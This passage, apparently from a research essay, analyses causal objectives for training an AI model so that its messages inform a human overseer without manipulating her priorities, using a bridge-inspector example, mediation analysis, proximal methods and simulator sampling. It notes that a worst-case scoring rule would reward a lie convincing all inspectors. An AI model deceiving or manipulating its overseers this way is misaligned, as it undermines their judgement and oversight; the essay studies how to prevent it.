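Any message that leaves the share who think the bridge weak at 40% scores a perfect 1, whether it changes nobody's mind or convinces the 40% who thought the bridge weak that it is sound and another 40% that it is weak. In the second case, its true score would be 0.2. The assumption has to hold for every message that training might produce, including ones the designer never imagined.

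### Choosing for the worst case

A designer who doesn't want to assume anything about q can train the assistant to maximise the lowest score that the trials allow. Explaining could score as little as 0.1, while handing over scores 0.5 for certain. The assistant therefore hands over if those are its only options, but stays silent if it may, because silence scores 1.

The rule behaves worse once lies are available. A message that convinces every inspector that the bridge is sound scores exactly 0.6, whatever the coupling, because her new belief is the same whoever she is. If silence is ruled out, this lie has the best guaranteed score. For any message other than silence itself, the lowest score that the trials allow is

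|m − 0.6|,

where m is again the share who think the bridge is weak afterwards. That is 0.6 if nobody thinks so, 0.2 if 40% do, 0.1 if 70% do and 0.4 if everyone does. A message that leaves inspectors divided gets a low guarantee because the designer can't tell who changed their mind. A message that makes them all agree removes that uncertainty, even if they all agree on something false.

Better information about inspectors reduces this bias. Separate results for veterans and newcomers raised the lowest possible q to 0.3, so explaining is guaranteed at least 0.5, which equals the second reviewer's score but is below the lie's. A mild assumption about people helps more here than a rule for coping with ignorance. If the designer is also confident that explaining talks no more than 4% of inspectors out of thinking the bridge is weak, the guarantee rises to 0.62 and explaining wins.

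All these ranges assume independent noise, and they can become much wider without it. Robins and colleagues give the exact limits for a simpler graph, in which the action affects a two-valued mediator and both affect a two-valued outcome. Suppose beliefs play no part, and 40% of inspectors would put safety first in silence. Among those who hear the explanation, 80% of the inspectors who put safety first sign, and so do 50% of the others. With independent noise, the score for explaining with the old priorities is

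0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62.

Without that assumption, the missing value could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. This graph has no recanting witness, so the whole range comes from not knowing whether the inspectors who would put safety first in silence are unusually easy or hard to please.

### Splitting the message

Another approach is to split the explanation into parts and send only some of them, as Robins and colleagues propose for medical treatments. As explained earlier, this can't give one inspector both the new belief and the old one, but it can produce scores we have already discussed.

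Suppose only the tone of the message affects her priorities directly, and the rest of the message, its content, can affect her signature directly. In the trial, the designer sends the message in a neutral tone. If her beliefs respond only to the content, she has the new belief throughout, and the trial measures the open-belief objective. If her beliefs respond only to the tone, she keeps the old belief throughout, and the trial measures the closed-belief objective. Robins and colleagues derive a different formula for each case. A trial with four groups, who receive the tone, the content, both or neither, could show which case is right.

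Splitting can still expose hidden problems. One of their examples is a trial of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness. People in the trial take the drug or a placebo as assigned, and can visit a clinic that treats a dangerous side effect. People outside the trial decide whether to buy the drug, and have no clinic. Some people are keener on medical treatment than others, which affects who takes the drug outside the trial and who accepts the clinic's help inside it. Experiments that vary only trial membership and the drug can't detect this common cause, but opening the clinic to people outside the trial could reveal it. Similarly, sending the content of an explanation without its usual tone could reveal a trait of inspectors that ordinary trials miss.

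### Splitting the belief as well

Vo and colleagues consider a finer division that starts by splitting the treatment into three parts, one acting directly on the witness, one on the mediator and one on the outcome. In the bridge example, one part of the message would change what the inspector believes, another would change her priorities without informing her, and a third would make signing easier.

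This still doesn't determine the held-preference score, so they use a recanting twin, which replaces one of the inspector's two beliefs with a random colleague's. Even the twin's score needs an assumption that no experiment can test. Among inspectors who look alike to the designer, how an inspector would sign if she thought the bridge weak must be unrelated to the priorities she would form if she thought it sound. Splitting the message means no one has to receive two versions of the same part, but the assumption is still about what one person would do under two different beliefs.

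Vo and colleagues remove this assumption by splitting the witness too. In their example, smoking delivers nicotine to the part of the brain that makes the hormone vasopressin. Vasopressin raises blood pressure when it is in the bloodstream, and when released within the brain it may change social behaviour in ways that increase stress. Both effects can change the risk of a heart attack. If an experimenter could set the two levels of vasopressin separately, one patient could have a smoker's level in the blood and a non-smoker's level in the brain at the same time. The remaining assumptions would then describe a situation that could exist, and an experiment could refute them.

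The experiment would still not reveal q, because setting a patient's two hormone levels separately doesn't show which levels she would have had if she hadn't smoked. So this division makes the twin's score easier to justify, but doesn't turn it into the held-preference score. For the bridge, the twin's score for explaining is 0.46 whatever q is. The division doesn't give a designer who already accepts independent noise a new score, but it does let them check some of what the score depends on.

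For an overseer, such a division would mean that believing "the bridge is weak" had two separate effects, one on how she judges the plan and one on what she cares about. An experimenter would have to change the first without the second, and check that her priorities stayed the same. It is hard to see how anyone could do this to a person, since she has only one opinion of the bridge and uses it for both.

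An organisation is easier to divide than a single person. A policy office could set the priorities while an inspector judges the plans, and the assistant could send its explanation only to the inspector. The new belief and the old priorities would then both exist, but in different people. We still wouldn't know what priorities the inspector would have had without the explanation.

### When beliefs or traits are hidden

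Everything so far assumes that an experimenter can at least see what each inspector believes. Two 2026 papers on recanting witnesses drop assumptions of this kind by using "proximal" methods, which replace something hidden with observable signs of it, called proxies. Both papers solve a different problem, so they don't settle the coupling.

Suppose inspectors who think the bridge is weak sign 80% of the time and the others sign 10% of the time, but the designer can't see who thinks what. The designer can use a quiz question as a proxy for this belief. Suppose 90% of those who think the bridge is weak answer "yes", as do 20% of the others. If the designer counts each "yes" as 0.9 and each "no" as −0.1, the average is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.8 for inspectors who think the bridge is weak and 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.1 for the others. These match the signing rates, so averaging the numbers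 over any group gives its signing rate, as long as belief affects quiz answers in the same way in every group. Statisticians call the rule that turns answers into numbers a bridge function, a name unrelated to the bridge in this example. Since the designer doesn't know the 90% and the 20%, the designer needs a second proxy to find the rule.

Wu, Bai and Cui (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, use this method when nobody can observe the witness itself. They estimate the effect that runs from the action directly to the mediator and on to the outcome. For the inspector, this is what the message would do by changing her priorities directly while her beliefs stayed as they would be in silence, or in symbols

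E[R(ā, B(ā), P(a, B(ā)))] − E[R(ā, B(ā), P(ā, B(ā)))].

A designer could use this to measure manipulation through tone. Only B(ā) appears, and Wu and colleagues stress that its two appearances in a term have the same value for the same person, so the calculation involves no coupling.

The proxies have to meet strict conditions. One of them, perhaps the quiz answer, may depend on the message only through her beliefs. The other may depend on the message directly, but must give no further information about her priorities or her signature once her beliefs and the message are fixed. If beliefs come in ten degrees, each proxy needs at least ten possible values. The method also still assumes a form of independence between situations that can't occur together.

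In *Proximal Path-Specific Inference*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider a case where the witness is visible, but a hidden trait may affect the action, the witness, the mediator and the outcome. As an application, they study whether good prenatal care reduces premature births by preventing pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy. Smoking is the witness, because care may persuade women to quit and smoking affects both pre-eclampsia and premature birth. Experiences of violence and racism may affect all four variables, but the birth records don't include them. Earlier analyses had suggested that care *raised* the risk of premature birth through pre-eclampsia, possibly because they included the path through smoking, and nicotine withdrawal might make pre-eclampsia worse.

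The main quantity in that paper is

E[R(a, B(a), P(ā, B(a)))],

in the inspector's notation, which is exactly the open-belief objective. So the method could help a designer who has chosen that objective but suspects that a hidden trait, such as anxiety, affects both inspectors' beliefs and their priorities. The designer would need two separate signs of anxiety, perhaps how often an inspector asks for explanations and how harshly she marked an unrelated report. Bai and colleagues also keep an independence assumption across situations, although it need hold only among people with the same hidden trait.

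Neither method estimates the joint distribution of B(a) and B(ā). The inspectors in the original example have no hidden traits, and the designer can see every belief they form, yet q could still be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4.

### Running the same person twice

Raghavan and Bareinboim's rule that a person goes through each causal process at most once separates the held-preference objective from the others, even for an experimenter with complete control over what enters each process in the inspector's head:

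| Objective | Beliefs it uses | Could an experiment sample it? | Score for explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-belief | Her new belief | Yes | 1 |
| Closed-belief | Her belief in silence | Yes | 1 |
| Recanting twin | Her new belief and a colleague's belief in silence | Yes, with two inspectors | 0.46 |
| Held-preference | Her new belief and her own belief in silence | No | 0.1 to 0.7 |

A computer program has no such limit, since it can run the same simulated inspector twice with the same noise. Farquhar and colleagues answer the identification problem this way. They say that further assumptions, such as "counterfactual independence", determine their objective, and that designers can adopt such assumptions in a simulated environment. An agent that sees only part of the delicate state can't compute the score, but a designer who knows the rest can.

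In a simulator, the programmer writes the noise terms and can make them independent, but the two bridge models showed that this alone doesn't determine the coupling. The coupling comes from f_B, the function that turns the message and the noise into a belief, which the programmer also writes. This is no problem for the agent, the ice-cream cone, and the person on the path, because the simulation is the whole world and its functions are correct by definition. But a simulated inspector is supposed to represent a real one, so her function can be wrong in ways that no trial would reveal.

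### Two ways to reuse the same noise

Ordinary programming choices can determine the coupling. For example, the inspector may think the bridge is sound, be unsure, or think it is weak. The probabilities of these beliefs are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 without the explanation, and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 after it. A simulator has to turn these probabilities into a belief for one inspector, and there are two common ways to do it.

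In *inverse-distribution sampling*, the program divides a line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each belief and each as long as that belief's probability. It draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the belief whose segment contains it. To simulate the same inspector under the other action, it keeps the number and resizes the segments to match the probabilities under that action.

*Gumbel-max sampling* gives each belief its own random number from a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel distribution. The program adds the logarithm of each belief's probability to its number and picks the belief with the highest total. For the same inspector under the other action, it keeps the random numbers and changes the probabilities. If p and p′ are the probabilities before and after, the share of inspectors who hold belief i both times is

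1 / Σ_j max(p_j / p_i, p′_j / p′_i).

For "unsure", this is 1/(1 + 1 + 1), or one third.

Both methods reproduce the shares exactly, so a simulator that uses either will match every trial, but the two methods produce different simulated individuals. As before, the inspector signs only if her new belief matches the priority that came with her old belief, so the score is the share of individuals who keep the same belief.

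| How the simulator picks beliefs | Sound both times | Unsure both times | Weak both times | Score for explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse, in the order sound, unsure, weak | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Inverse, in the order sound, weak, unsure | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.73 |
| New random numbers each time | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.32 |

Listing the same three beliefs in a different order changes the score from 0.6 to 0.8. If the second reviewer signed 70% of the time, one order would train the assistant to hand the case over and the other would train it to explain. A programmer might choose the order without noticing it mattered.

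Gumbel-max sampling avoids this accident because the order of the list doesn't affect it. It also ensures that a simulated inspector switches from one belief to another only if the message has raised the odds of the new belief relative to the old one. This is a version of monotonicity for any number of beliefs, and it may well be a sensible assumption about people. But the two inverse samplers in the table have the same property in this example, so we can't use it to decide which of the three scores is right.

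With only two beliefs, both methods make q as large as it can be, so explaining scores 0.7 in the original bridge example. They give the same answer because they share an assumption. Another simulator could use the random number u in silence and 1 − u after the explanation. It would also match every trial, but q would be 0.1 and explaining would score 0.1.

### Language models as simulated people

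A designer could ask a language model to play the inspector. The prompt describes her and includes the assistant's message, and the model writes what she thinks of the bridge. The model produces its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. To get a counterfactual, the designer records the random numbers from a run without the explanation and reuses them in a run with it.

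Each token involves the same choice of sampling method as before, so two programs could produce equally realistic inspectors and still pair their beliefs differently. Differences in reply length can also change the pairing. Suppose the model outputs "weak" with probability 0.4 when the assistant stays silent and 0.7 after the explanation, and the program assigns random numbers to positions in the text. If the verdict is the tenth token in both replies, both verdicts use the same random number, q is 0.4 and explaining scores 0.7. An extra "Well" at the start of the second reply makes its verdict the eleventh token, which uses a different random number. If this happens every time, the verdicts are independent, q is 0.28 and explaining scores 0.46, so the assistant would hand the case over because of an irrelevant word.

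Adding the inspector's experience, past reports and existing knowledge of the bridge to the prompt would help, because less would then depend on the random numbers. If these descriptions predicted real inspectors' beliefs almost perfectly, both with and without the explanation, q would hardly vary, because almost no randomness would be left to couple. The designer could check the predictions against separate groups of real inspectors. But people are rarely that predictable. Where similar inspectors still disagree, the simulator has to determine which of them would have changed their minds. Ordinary text about people provides little evidence for this, since it never shows the same person both hearing an explanation and not hearing it.

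When the overseer is itself a language model, as when developers use one AI system to score another, the designer can run a copy of it without the explanation and record its stated priorities. The designer can then run it again with the explanation, using the same random numbers, and insert the recorded priorities before it gives its score. This doesn't require guessing how a real person would have responded, because the program is the overseer and can be run twice.

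Even so, the score would depend on how the overseer's software picks tokens. Replacing one sampling method with another could change whether training favoured explaining or handing over, even if every reply kept the same probability and nobody who talked to the overseer could notice the difference. The designer could avoid this by having the overseer always choose the most probable token, which removes the randomness and leaves only one possible coupling. But the overseer would still score with a new belief and old priorities that it might never combine on its own.
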